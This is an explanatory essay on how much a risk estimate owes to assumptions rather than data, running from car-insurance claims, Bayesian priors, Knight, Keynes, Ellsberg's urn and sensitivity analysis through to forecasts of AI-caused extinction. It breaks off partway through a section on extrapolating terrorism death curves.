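# When a risk estimate depends mostly on its assumptions rather than its data

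## What a risk estimate is made of

A risk estimate is a number for how likely some harm is within a stated period, such as the chance that a car is in a collision next year or that a dam fails before 2100. Insurers use these numbers to set premiums, and governments use them to decide which dangers deserve money and laws. Every estimate combines data, which are observations that could have come out differently, with assumptions, which are whatever the estimator has to suppose to get from those observations to the number. The mix varies widely, and a reader can't tell it from the number alone, because the same percentage could come from millions of records or from one person's hunch.

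Risk estimates in car insurance depend mostly on data. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025) reports that American insurers receive 5.9 collision claims per 100 insured vehicle years on recent models, where a vehicle year is one vehicle insured for one year. The institute counts real claims, and the companies that supply them cover more than 85% of the American market for private passenger vehicles, according to Huang's *Auto insurance*. If drivers had crashed half as often, the figure would have been about 3.

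Two estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 are near the other end. They come from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In an account written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments) and 3% among AI specialists, about eight times as high. Neither median is based on a count of past cases, and it is much harder to name an observation, available when the forecasts closed in October 2022, that would have halved them.

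### Two meanings of probability

For the insurer, a probability is a frequency, the number of claims divided by vehicle years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes two problems with this definition. An event that happens only once, such as a particular election, can only have a frequency of 0 or 1. A frequency is also always relative to a reference class, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who does not smoke belongs to the classes of men, non-smokers and male non-smokers, and the share who live to 80 is different in each.

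Human extinction has no past cases to count, so the tournament's figures are degrees of belief. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, describes them this way in its title. The classic way to define a degree of belief is by betting. Someone believes to degree 3% that an event will happen if 3 cents is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if it does. This definition is awkward for extinction because nobody would be around to collect, so philosophers ask only which price the person regards as fair.

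A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other. If the prices they put on bets break the rules of probability, a clever opponent can sell them a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But we can't use this rule to decide between 0.38% and 3%, because either can belong to a consistent set of beliefs.

Engineers also distinguish variation in the world, which they call aleatory uncertainty, from lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of wind on a building. Gusts vary however much anyone measures them, but the engineer's description of them comes from a limited record, and a longer record would improve it. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* gives an example of purely epistemic uncertainty, a river whose width someone has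 measured at only five points. Which kind applies can depend on the question. A lecture from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses the example of a crack spreading through a weld. The copper content of the metal varies if the question is about a randomly chosen spot, but at one particular spot it is a fact that someone could in principle find out. The gap between the tournament's two medians is epistemic, because both groups were forecasting the same future.

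### An everyday estimate and its assumptions

The insurer also makes assumptions. Suppose a driver buys a small sports car and wants to know the chance of a collision claim in the coming year. On the Highway Loss Data Institute's scale, where the average vehicle scores 100, small sports cars have a claim frequency of 52, or about 3.1 claims per 100 vehicle years. The smallest four-door cars score 149, or about 8.8. A driver who adopts the 3.1 figure assumes that next year's roads will resemble those of the recent past, and that other owners of small sports cars drive in a similar way. The second assumption may well be false because, as Huang points out, sports cars often belong to households with more vehicles than drivers and so spend many days parked. Somebody who commutes in one should expect a higher rate.

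Even here, assumptions supply part of the number, and the useful question is how large a part. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest that estimates of accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on which past data are used. That seems fair for an insurer that knows the car and the driver, but too low for anyone who does not, since the vehicle classes alone differ by nearly three to one. Either way, the records limit the answer, and no defensible choice of reference class would give the sports-car driver a risk of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction through AI has no suitable reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

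### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). For example, in a survey after the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The median among the specialists who answered rose from 2% to 6%.

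The chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and extinction follows cannot be larger than the chance of extinction overall. The superforecasters' figures were 1% for extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 and 0.225% for extinction overall. One person who held both would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less, since 1% of anything higher exceeds 0.225%. A group's medians need not fit together this way, and the two questions described extinction in slightly different terms. Still, a low estimate of extinction risk can result largely from a low estimate of the chance that AGI arrives.

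Bayes' rule uses conditional probability to say how evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the hypothesis is true before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of seeing the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true. The updated probability of the hypothesis is the prior multiplied by P(E | H) / P(E), so it rises when the evidence is more probable under the hypothesis than it is overall, and falls when it is less probable.

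Take a new car model that is either a high-claim type, with 9 claims per 100 vehicle years, or a low-claim type, with 3. (For simplicity, no car has more than one claim a year.) One analyst starts with a 50% prior that it is the high-claim type, the other with 10%. Bayes' rule then gives each of them these probabilities for the high-claim type:

| What the records show | Prior of 50% | Prior of 10% |
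|---|---|---|
| 1 vehicle year, with a claim | 75% | 25% |
| 1 vehicle year, no claim | 48% | 9% |
| 100 vehicle years, 9 claims | 98% | 87% |
| 100 vehicle years, 3 claims | 5% | 0.6% |

With a single vehicle year of data, the risk estimate depends more on which analyst makes it than on whether the car crashed. The two analysts largely agree once they have a hundred vehicle years, because their estimates then depend mostly on the records. Li and colleagues describe the same effect in engineering, where the subjective influence of a model's assumptions gradually diminishes as data come in.

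The two analysts agreed about the likelihoods, 9 in 100 and 3 in 100, and disagreed only about the prior. People who argue about AI often disagree about the likelihoods too. One person sees an impressive new system as a sign of danger, while another thinks it was just as likely to appear in a world where everything goes well. For the second person, the likelihood is the same under both hypotheses, so the new system gives them no reason to move from their prior.

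### Models, parameters and structure

Most risk estimates that are not simple counts come from a model, a simplified description of how the harm happens. A parameter is a quantity in the model that needs a value. A structural assumption is a choice about how the model is built, such as which steps it includes and whether they are independent.

Li and colleagues give about the simplest model possible. A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and vary independently, the probability of failure is 0.27%. The averages and standard deviations are parameters, and raising the standard deviation of strength from 10 to 12 increases the result to about 0.9%. Independence is a structural assumption.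 If the storms that load the structure also weaken it, so that strength and load have a correlation of −0.5, the same formula gives about 0.8%. With a correlation of +0.5, it gives 0.03%. These last two results differ by a factor of nearly thirty, though the measurements of average strength and average load are the same.

Larger models rarely have a simple formula, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from the range the analyst has assumed, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times to see how often each result occurs. A simulation of the original structure with 100,000 runs would show about 270 failures, and that figure would be only as reliable as the assumptions used to produce it.

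An estimate based on a large body of data can still depend on a structural assumption. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the chance of an attack falls along a regular line as the number of deaths rises. Extending that line to the death of the whole human race gives a probability of extinction by terrorism of 3 in a billion over the next fifty years. If the line bends very slightly downwards beyond the attacks on record, that probability falls by a factor of a thousand or more. More records of ordinary attacks would not settle whether it bends.

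Estimates of asteroid risk also extrapolate, from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has observed, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept the extrapolation there. I think it is fair to treat the two cases differently.

Physics supports the extension in the asteroid case. An impact's energy determines how much dust it throws up, and data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how the deadliness of terrorism should scale.

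### Judgment as an input

When neither counts nor theory can supply an input, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people's judgment. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* sets out the usual steps. The organisers define the question precisely, choose the experts, decide how the experts will express their uncertainty and review the evidence with them. They then ask the questions in a way that limits known biases such as overconfidence, and record the experts' reasons. Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, recommend the method when policy decisions cannot wait for conclusive evidence, and add that experts can help choose a model's structure as well as its numbers.

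A probability elicited from an expert is data about what the expert believes, but using it as the actual risk is an assumption. Surveying a thousand experts instead of thirty measures expert belief more precisely, but doesn't show that the belief is accurate. A forecaster's past record can help show that, which is why people consult superforecasters. Hadshar notes that their record is mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. Applying it to AI in 2100 requires another assumption.

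### When the assumptions drive the number

An estimate is assumption-driven if it varies more across defensible assumptions than across the results the data could plausibly have shown. In the table of car claims, the estimate from one vehicle year is assumption-driven, because changing the prior moves it by 39 to 50 percentage points, while changing the record moves it by 16 to 27. The estimate from a hundred vehicle years is not, because changing the prior moves it by at most 11 points, while changing the record from 3 claims to 9 moves it by more than 85.

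"Plausibly" here means plausible before anyone saw the data. If it covered only chance variation in which cases were recorded, an insurer with millions of claims would have almost none, and even a trivial disagreement over method would make its estimates count as assumption-driven.

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) made a narrower version of this comparison with real financial data. In *Nonstandard Errors*, they gave 164 research teams the same 17 years of trading records and asked them, among other things, how a market's efficiency had changed from year to year. Each team had to decide how to measure efficiency, how often to sample prices and what to count as an outlier. The middle half of their answers spanned 6.7 percentage points, around a median of −1.1% a year. Sampling error alone would typically have produced a span of 3.4 points. Answers lay closer together among teams whose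 results were easier to reproduce, so not all of the excess reflects equally good choices. An assumption-driven estimate can still be right, though not because of its data, and the definition counts only defensible assumptions, ones that a competent person could hold after hearing the objections.

More formal tests of this dependence exist, but a reader can learn a lot by questioning a published figure in a sensible order. Spiegelhalter and Riesch, in *Don't know, can't know* (2011), distinguish uncertainty inside a model (about the event, the parameters and the choice of model) from uncertainty outside it (about inadequacies that the modellers acknowledge or have not noticed). It helps to start with the uncertainty outside the model, because a fault there can make precision inside the model useless.

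1. What exactly is the event, by what date, and on what condition? The specialists' median of 3% was for extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, their median was 12%.
2. Are the outcomes, and the process that would produce them, defined well enough for one probability to be more justified than another? If they are not, better inputs will not help.
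3. Does the number come from a count, a model or people's judgment? Behind a count there is a reference class that somebody chose, and behind a judgment there is a choice of whom to ask and how.
4. Which structural assumptions does it need, and would another careful analyst have made different ones?
5. Which parameter values did someone measure, and which did someone guess? How far does the result move across the values that informed people would accept?
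6. What else could the data have shown, and how far would the figure have moved if they had? If the answer is "less than it moves when a careful analyst changes an assumption", the estimate is assumption-driven.

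## Deciding whether the risk can be given a probability at all

Some dangers may be so poorly defined, or so unlike anything in the past, that the evidence gives no reason to prefer one probability to another. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have argued since the 1920s about whether this ever happens. One side points to cases where nobody has a method for calculating a probability. The other replies that anyone who has to bet can name a price for the bet, which amounts to giving a probability.

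### Knight on risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight set out to explain where business profits come from, and noticed that many hazards don't explain them. For example, a champagne maker loses some bottles every year because they burst. The proportion hardly changes, so the maker treats the loss as a fixed cost and charges customers for it. A maker with too few bottles for the proportion to be stable can share losses with others, as insurance does.

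Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. The chance that a building burns down has to come from records of fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because no past cases are similar enough to help much. The manufacturer makes an estimate and then judges how far to trust it. People express that judgment as a fraction, like a probability, but Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat it as an objective probability. He used "risk" for situations where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for those where we don't.

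Economists often cite this as a sharp division, but Knight also called it a matter of degree. No case is entirely unique, so anyone can group it with others by defining similarity loosely enough. The manufacturer could look up what share of past factory extensions succeeded, although Knight doubted that anyone would act on the answer. He took more seriously the idea of grouping one person's past judgments on all sorts of questions, since this is roughly how businesses decide whom to put in charge. Knight also conceded that the distinction does not change what someone does when facing a single, isolated decision, because that person has to act on some estimate either way.

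Knight's argument shows why an insurer can set a premium for the risk of fire but not for the risk that a factory extension fails. The manufacturer may still have a degree of belief about whether the extension will succeed, but other people have little means of checking it.

### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the British economist John Maynard Keynes treated a probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, namely how strongly it is rational to believe the conclusion given the evidence. He argued that this degree of belief often cannot be given a number, and that sometimes we cannot even say which of two things is more likely. In one of his examples, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally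 likely. Keynes advised deciding on a whim and wasting no time on the debate.

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, would quote a price on practically anything, but this doesn't show that every risk can be given a probability. A quote shows at most that the underwriter thinks the probability is lower than the price as a share of the sum insured. In August 1912, Lloyd's underwriters charged 60% of the sum insured to cover a loss if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidential election, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. These add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make 10% whichever of the three won. Keynes pointed out that the broker can make that profit without believing any of the figures.

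Keynes also discussed a court case from 1911. A woman had reached the last 50 of a newspaper's beauty competition, in which one man would choose 12 winners, but the organiser gave her no reasonable chance to attend the selection. The court had to value her lost chance, and an appeal judge thought the average chance of success was about one in four. But she had come first in her district, which improved her chances by some unknown amount, and nobody could quantify the man's taste. The court had to ignore that evidence to get one in four. Keynes accepted this as rough justice, but not as a measurement of her chance of winning.

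Keynes (1937), in a later article, *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately uncertain. The most uncertain were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention, for which "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". People have to act anyway, and he thought they mostly do so by assuming that the present will continue, trusting current prices and copying everyone else. He warned that opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as a matter of degree, with quantifiable risk as the special case.

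### The reply from betting

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, objected in 1926 that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described. He proposed measuring belief by the odds at which a person would bet. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar theory independently, and *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) is its best-known statement.

This method can put a number on the chance of rain in Keynes's example. The walker is offered a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. With one red ball in the urn, the walker will presumably bet on rain, and with 99, on drawing a red ball. Somewhere in between, the walker switches. If that happens at 40 red balls, the walker's probability of rain is 40%.

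Leonard Savage, an American statistician, generalised the idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that a person whose choices between gambles obey seven postulates behaves as though they had one definite probability for every event and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value to that person of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

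The proof is valid, but it assumes part of what Keynes denied. Savage's first postulate requires that a person can rank any two gambles, and de Finetti's definition requires a single price at which the person would either buy or sell a bet. Keynes's walker may have no preference anywhere between 25 and 60 red balls. The method forces the walker to choose anyway, and the walker may do so on a whim, as with the umbrella.

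A second walker could look at the same sky and switch at 5 red balls. Being consistent doesn't show which walker is right, just as it doesn't show which of the tournament's two medians is right. A number is justified only if some of the evidence counts against the alternatives, so that a person who gave a very different answer would be making a mistake that others could point out.

De Finetti explained how people who start with different probabilities can come to agree. Suppose they are watching a long series of similar events and think the order of the results carries no information. Their probabilities will converge as they see more of the same results, as happened with the two analysts of car claims, unless one of them began by ruling something out entirely. There is no such series of results for an event that happens at most once.

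### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, devised choices in which people treat known and unknown odds differently. In the version described by Econport, an economics teaching site, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Ellsberg compared bet A with bet B, and bet C with bet D.

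| Bet | Wins on | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 30 |
| B | black | 0 to 60 |
| C | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| D | black or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer A to B, and also prefer D to C. No set of probabilities fits both choices. If A is better than B because it is more likely to win, then

P(red) > P(black).

If D is better than C for the same reason, then

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

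Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first preference. The choices also break one of Savage's postulates. C is the same as A, and D the same as B, except that yellow now wins. That improvement is identical for both bets, so it should not reverse anyone's preference.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described people who preferred bets with a known number of winning balls because they acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied, though they did not expect the worst. He concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately.

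Savage offered his postulates as rules that a reasonable person would accept on reflection, not as a description of behaviour, so he could have dismissed careless mistakes. But Ellsberg described people who made these choices deliberately and did not wish to obey the postulates. That is good evidence that people care about how much they know about the odds, which a single number leaves out.

It is weaker evidence that they are right to care. A defender of Savage can answer that nobody has reason to expect more black balls than yellow, so 30 of each is the sensible estimate and A and B are equally good. The urn is also an easy case, because everyone knows the three colours and the total number of balls.

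### A range instead of a number

The statistician Peter Walley developed a middle position in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities used when the evidence does not single out one. Walley dropped the requirement that a person buy and sell a bet at the same price. The most someone would pay for a bet that returns $1 if an event happens is their lower probability for the event, and the least they would sell it for is their upper probability. They decline to trade at prices between the two.

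In Ellsberg's urn, the lower and upper probabilities of red are both one third. A cautious person who relies only on the stated counts would put the probability of black between zero and two thirds. The Lloyd's quotes of 1912 were selling prices, so they gave only upper probabilities. Someone who gives a range of probabilities can still be consistent, because an opponent cannot trap them with bets they refuse to make.

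Data also changes a range of probabilities. The two analysts of car claims began with priors of 10% and 50% that a new model was a high-claim type. Someone who found both priors defensible could start with the whole range between them. After one vehicle year with a claim, the range would be 25% to 75%, slightly wider than before. After a hundred vehicle years with nine claims, it would be 87% to 98%.

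An estimator who starts with a range from 0 to 100% will still have that range after any number of records, because it includes priors too extreme for those records to shift much. The estimator has to rule out some of these priors before the data can narrow the range. The ends of a range also need justifying, just as a single number does, and people disagree about how to make decisions with a range. Still, Walley's use of ranges lets an estimator say that the evidence supports an upper limit on the risk but not a specific number below it.

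### Five checks

A risk cannot be given a probability, even in principle, if its outcomes or the process producing them are too ill-defined to justify one probability over another. Five checks help identify such risks.

The first check is whether anyone has defined the outcome. "AI will turn out badly" has no probability until someone explains what counts as badly. Rewriting the question can fix this, but the new question is sometimes about something else. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. The question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96% for the exams, but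 think that exam results are little help in predicting even whether AI will replace workers.

A risk is also hard to give a probability when nobody knows the full list of outcomes. Someone estimating in 1937 when a new invention would become obsolete had to allow for rivals that nobody had yet imagined. Adding an "anything else" category completes the list, but the forecaster still needs a basis for its probability. Forecasters who allow for the chance that their own model is wrong face the same problem. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, they can only guess, since no model can estimate the probability of its own failure. That is slightly too strong, because forecasters could count how often similar models have failed, though similar models are hard to find for a new kind of danger.

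The process that produces the harm should also be reasonably stable. Champagne bottles, for example, burst at a steady rate while the glass and the wine stay the same. As Knight observed, someone still has to judge whether past proportions will continue, because the records cannot show this.

Publishing a risk estimate can change whether the event happens. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a flood forecast may lead people to build a wall. The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a flood if nobody builds the wall. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is harder for AI. An asteroid has a clear baseline, in which nobody tries to deflect it. But AI would not exist without human activity, and companies already work to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow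 instructions. A forecaster therefore has to specify how much safety work the baseline includes.

The final consideration is whether any observation could count against the number. If American insurers received 12 collision claims per 100 vehicle years next year, the forecast of 5.9 would clearly have been poor. But a 3% chance of a single event is compatible with either outcome. Forecasters can partly make up for this by stating in advance which earlier developments would raise or lower their figure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on ordinary questions cannot substitute for such a test when events are very rare.

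Some of these checks matter more than others. If the outcome isn't defined, the number isn't a probability of anything. An open-ended list or an unstable process can be nearly as serious, unless the evidence still sets an upper or lower bound. A forecaster can usually deal with the effects of publication by stating a condition. A number that no observation could count against may still be right, but nobody will be able to find out whether it is.

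### Induction, deduction and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate comes from past observations, as in car insurance. A deductive estimate follows from a model of the world that people have good reason to trust. In their example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two thirds. He has worked out that the thief is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them, so the only unknown is which bust holds it. A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. The three correspond closely to Knight's examples of the burning buildings, the perfect die and the factory extension, respectively.

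Induction becomes less reliable as the new case becomes less like the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but an analyst could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each of these classes of event would suggest a different frequency.

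Several studies have tried to deduce how much computing power human-level AI would need. They assume it would need as much computation as a human brain performs, and they also have to assume how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even if both assumptions held, the result would not help predict whether people would lose control of such a system.

One criticism of subjective estimates is that judgment still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and calling an estimate subjective only excuses the forecaster from showing it. But a subjective number can be useful even if it hasn't been justified, because it tells others what the forecaster believes more precisely than a word like "unlikely", which readers interpret differently. If the forecaster moves from 1% to 5%, others can also see how much their mind has changed.

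### Asteroid impact, an event nobody has observed

In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, estimates of asteroid risk combine induction, from counts of small impacts, with deduction, from the physics of how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. A calculation with invented figures shows the steps. Suppose instruments record 100 impacts a year above some small energy, 10 a year above ten times that energy and 1 a year above a hundred times. Each tenfold rise in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. If the threshold for ruined harvests is 100 million times the small energy, which is eight tenfold rises, the expected frequency is

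100 / 10⁸ = 0.000001 a year,

or about one in a million years. If each tenfold rise made impacts eight times rarer instead of ten, the answer would be 100 / 8⁸, or about six in a million years. If the threshold were ten times higher, it would be one in ten million years.

So the assumptions matter here too, and a careful analyst could be wrong by a factor of ten. But nobody could defend a figure of one in a hundred years, because small and large asteroids obey the same laws of motion, and astronomers can check the extended pattern against craters on the Moon and telescope counts of large asteroids still in orbit.

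Researchers can use physics to calculate how much dust from an asteroid impact would ruin a harvest, but not how many people would survive on stored food, fishing or crops grown under lamps. Estimating the risk of extinction by asteroid therefore also requires a judgment about human behaviour.

### Four cases on one scale

The table applies the five checks to car accidents, asteroids, AI-enabled cybercrime and AI-caused extinction.

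| Check | Car accidents | Asteroid impact | AI-enabled cybercrime | AI-caused extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | Yes | Yes, above a stated energy | Yes, if investigators can tell that attackers used AI | Clear for the deaths, less clear for the cause |
| Known list of outcomes | Yes | Yes, for physical effects | Partly, as attackers invent new methods | No |
| Stable process | Mostly, from year to year | Yes | Only over short periods | No |
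| Effect of publishing | Small | Small, unless someone can deflect the asteroid | Attackers and defenders both adapt | Possibly large, through laws, investment and research |
| Observations that could count against the number | Next year's claims | New impacts and telescope surveys | Later counts of attacks | Indirect ones only |

Cybercrime falls in the middle. Attacks happen often enough to count, so an insurer could reasonably forecast next year's claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Estimating how many of those claims are due to AI is harder, because it requires a figure for uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI. That figure depends on a judgment about what the same criminals would have managed without AI. A fairly narrow range may be reasonable for next year's forecast, but a forecast for 2040 would require assumptions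 about the attackers, defenders and AI systems of that time, and last year's claims provide little evidence about any of them.

Extinction through AI is much further along the scale, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe even this as a difference of "degree, not kind". They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, but they think the present estimates lack justification, and they allow that this could change. On that view, the useful question is how wide a range of probabilities the evidence leaves open.

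Whether AI-caused extinction can be given a probability depends heavily on how far ahead the forecast looks. If a forecaster gave a 50% chance of extinction by next month, others could point out the mistake by asking what system would cause it and how. Over a longer period, new kinds of system and new ways of using them could appear, so fewer estimates can be challenged this way. The tournament's two groups of forecasters gave medians of 0.38% and 3% for extinction by 2100, and the evidence then available didn't show that either group had made such a mistake.

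## Measuring how much of a number comes from assumptions

Six tests can help a reader judge whether a published risk figure depends mostly on assumptions. Five need only a calculator, and the sixth involves grading how people obtained each input.

### Swapping the prior

Suppose an engineer wants to know the yearly chance of an explosion at a new kind of chemical plant, which has run for four years without one. A convenient prior for such a probability is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It has the same effect as having already watched the plant for a years with an explosion and b years without. After n more years, k of them with an explosion, the engineer's estimate is

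(a + k) / (a + b + n).

One engineer thinks the plant is too unfamiliar to compare with anything and starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Another thinks it resembles older plants, which explode about once in a thousand years of operation, and starts from Beta(1, 999).

| Record | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) | Estimate from Beta(1, 999) |
|---|---|---|
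| 4 years, no explosions | 16.7% | 0.10% |
| 4 years, 1 with an explosion | 33.3% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 years, no explosions | 0.0100% | 0.0091% |
| 10,000 years, 10 with an explosion | 0.110% | 0.100% |

With four years of data, swapping the prior changes the estimate by a factor of 167. A different four-year record, even one with an explosion every year, would change either engineer's estimate by at most a factor of five, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of prior. With 10,000 years of operation, spread over many plants, the two engineers' estimates would differ by only about 10%, while ten explosions instead of none would raise either estimate elevenfold. The engineers would need about 1,000 years without an explosion before their estimates came within a factor of two of each other.

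This test depends on choosing defensible priors. If an inspector found that the new plant used the same reactors as the old ones, at the same pressure, Beta(1, 1) would be hard to defend because it ignores that evidence. Replacing it would remove much of the gap without any new years of operation.

When there have been no trials, n is zero and the formula gives a / (a + b), which is just the prior. Counting every AI system so far as a trial that ended safely would inform an estimate of extinction risk from AI only if those systems resemble the ones people worry about. Similarly, titotal points out that a count of deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present technology.

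### Splitting the spread

Many estimates multiply several uncertain quantities. For example, an engineer might estimate yearly deaths from gas leaks by multiplying the number of leaks per year, the share that reach a town, and the average number of deaths from each leak that does. Suppose good records give the number of leaks to within a factor of 1.5, meaning the true value could be up to 1.5 times higher or lower. Suppose also that the share that reach a town is uncertain by a factor of 3, and that the deaths per leak are a guess, uncertain by a factor of 10.

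Suppose also that the factors are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the normal distribution. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. If factor i is uncertain by a multiple mᵢ, its share of the variance is

(ln mᵢ)² / [(ln m₁)² + (ln m₂)² + (ln m₃)²].

| Factor | Uncertain by a multiple of | (ln m)² | Share of variance |
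|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leaks | 1.5 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Share that reach a town | 3 | 1.21 | 18% |
| Deaths in each case | 10 | 5.30 | 79% |

The final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 13.2. Perfect records of leaks would reduce that only to 12.8, while perfect knowledge of the deaths in each case would reduce it to 3.2. An engineer could therefore spend years collecting leak data and hardly make the estimate more precise, even though it would look far better researched.

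The calculation is roughly right for AI estimates that multiply several probabilities, such as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise estimate, although a probability can't exceed 1 and a lognormal factor can. It also assumes that the factors are independent. If the leaks that reach towns tend to be the deadliest, so that the logarithms of those two factors have a correlation of 0.5, the final estimate is uncertain by a multiple of 21 instead of 13. There is also no single correct way to divide the variance between two correlated factors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

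For models that are not simple products, analysts can use Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The basic index for an input Xᵢ and an output Y is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ is fixed and all the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot from one value of Xᵢ to another, the index is high. A second version, the total index, also includes any effect Xᵢ has only in combination with other inputs.

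Analysts who change one input at a time miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a plant floods only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump independently has a 50% chance of failing. An analyst who starts with both pumps working and switches off one at a time will never see a flood, and may conclude that neither pump matters. In the Sobol calculation, each pump has a basic index of one third, and the combination accounts for the remaining third, so each pump has a total index of two thirds.

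Changing one input at a time covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. Ten inputs that can each be low, medium or high have 59,049 combinations, and an analyst who starts with every input at medium and changes one at a time tests 21 of them.

Changing one input at a time is good enough for a linear model, in which the effects add up, but many models are not linear. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed 18 papers in economics and finance, 16 of which dealt with nonlinear models. Even so, 8 of the 18 changed inputs one at a time, and 5 changed them together. Engineering papers did better, with 38 out of 65 changing inputs together.

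### Extending the curve

The estimate of a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within fifty years came from extending a curve far beyond the attacks on record. The data appear to come from *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013), which analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. That paper contains no estimate for extinction. It examines whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by the paper's count, was a statistical outlier.

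Above 10 deaths, the attacks fit a power law, a curve on which every tenfold rise in deaths divides the frequency by the same amount. If an attack kills at least 10 people, the chance that it kills at least x is

(x / 10)^(1 − α).

Clauset and Woodard estimated the exponent α at 2.4, with a standard error of 0.1. An exponent of 2.4 means that attacks become about 25 times rarer with every tenfold rise in deaths.

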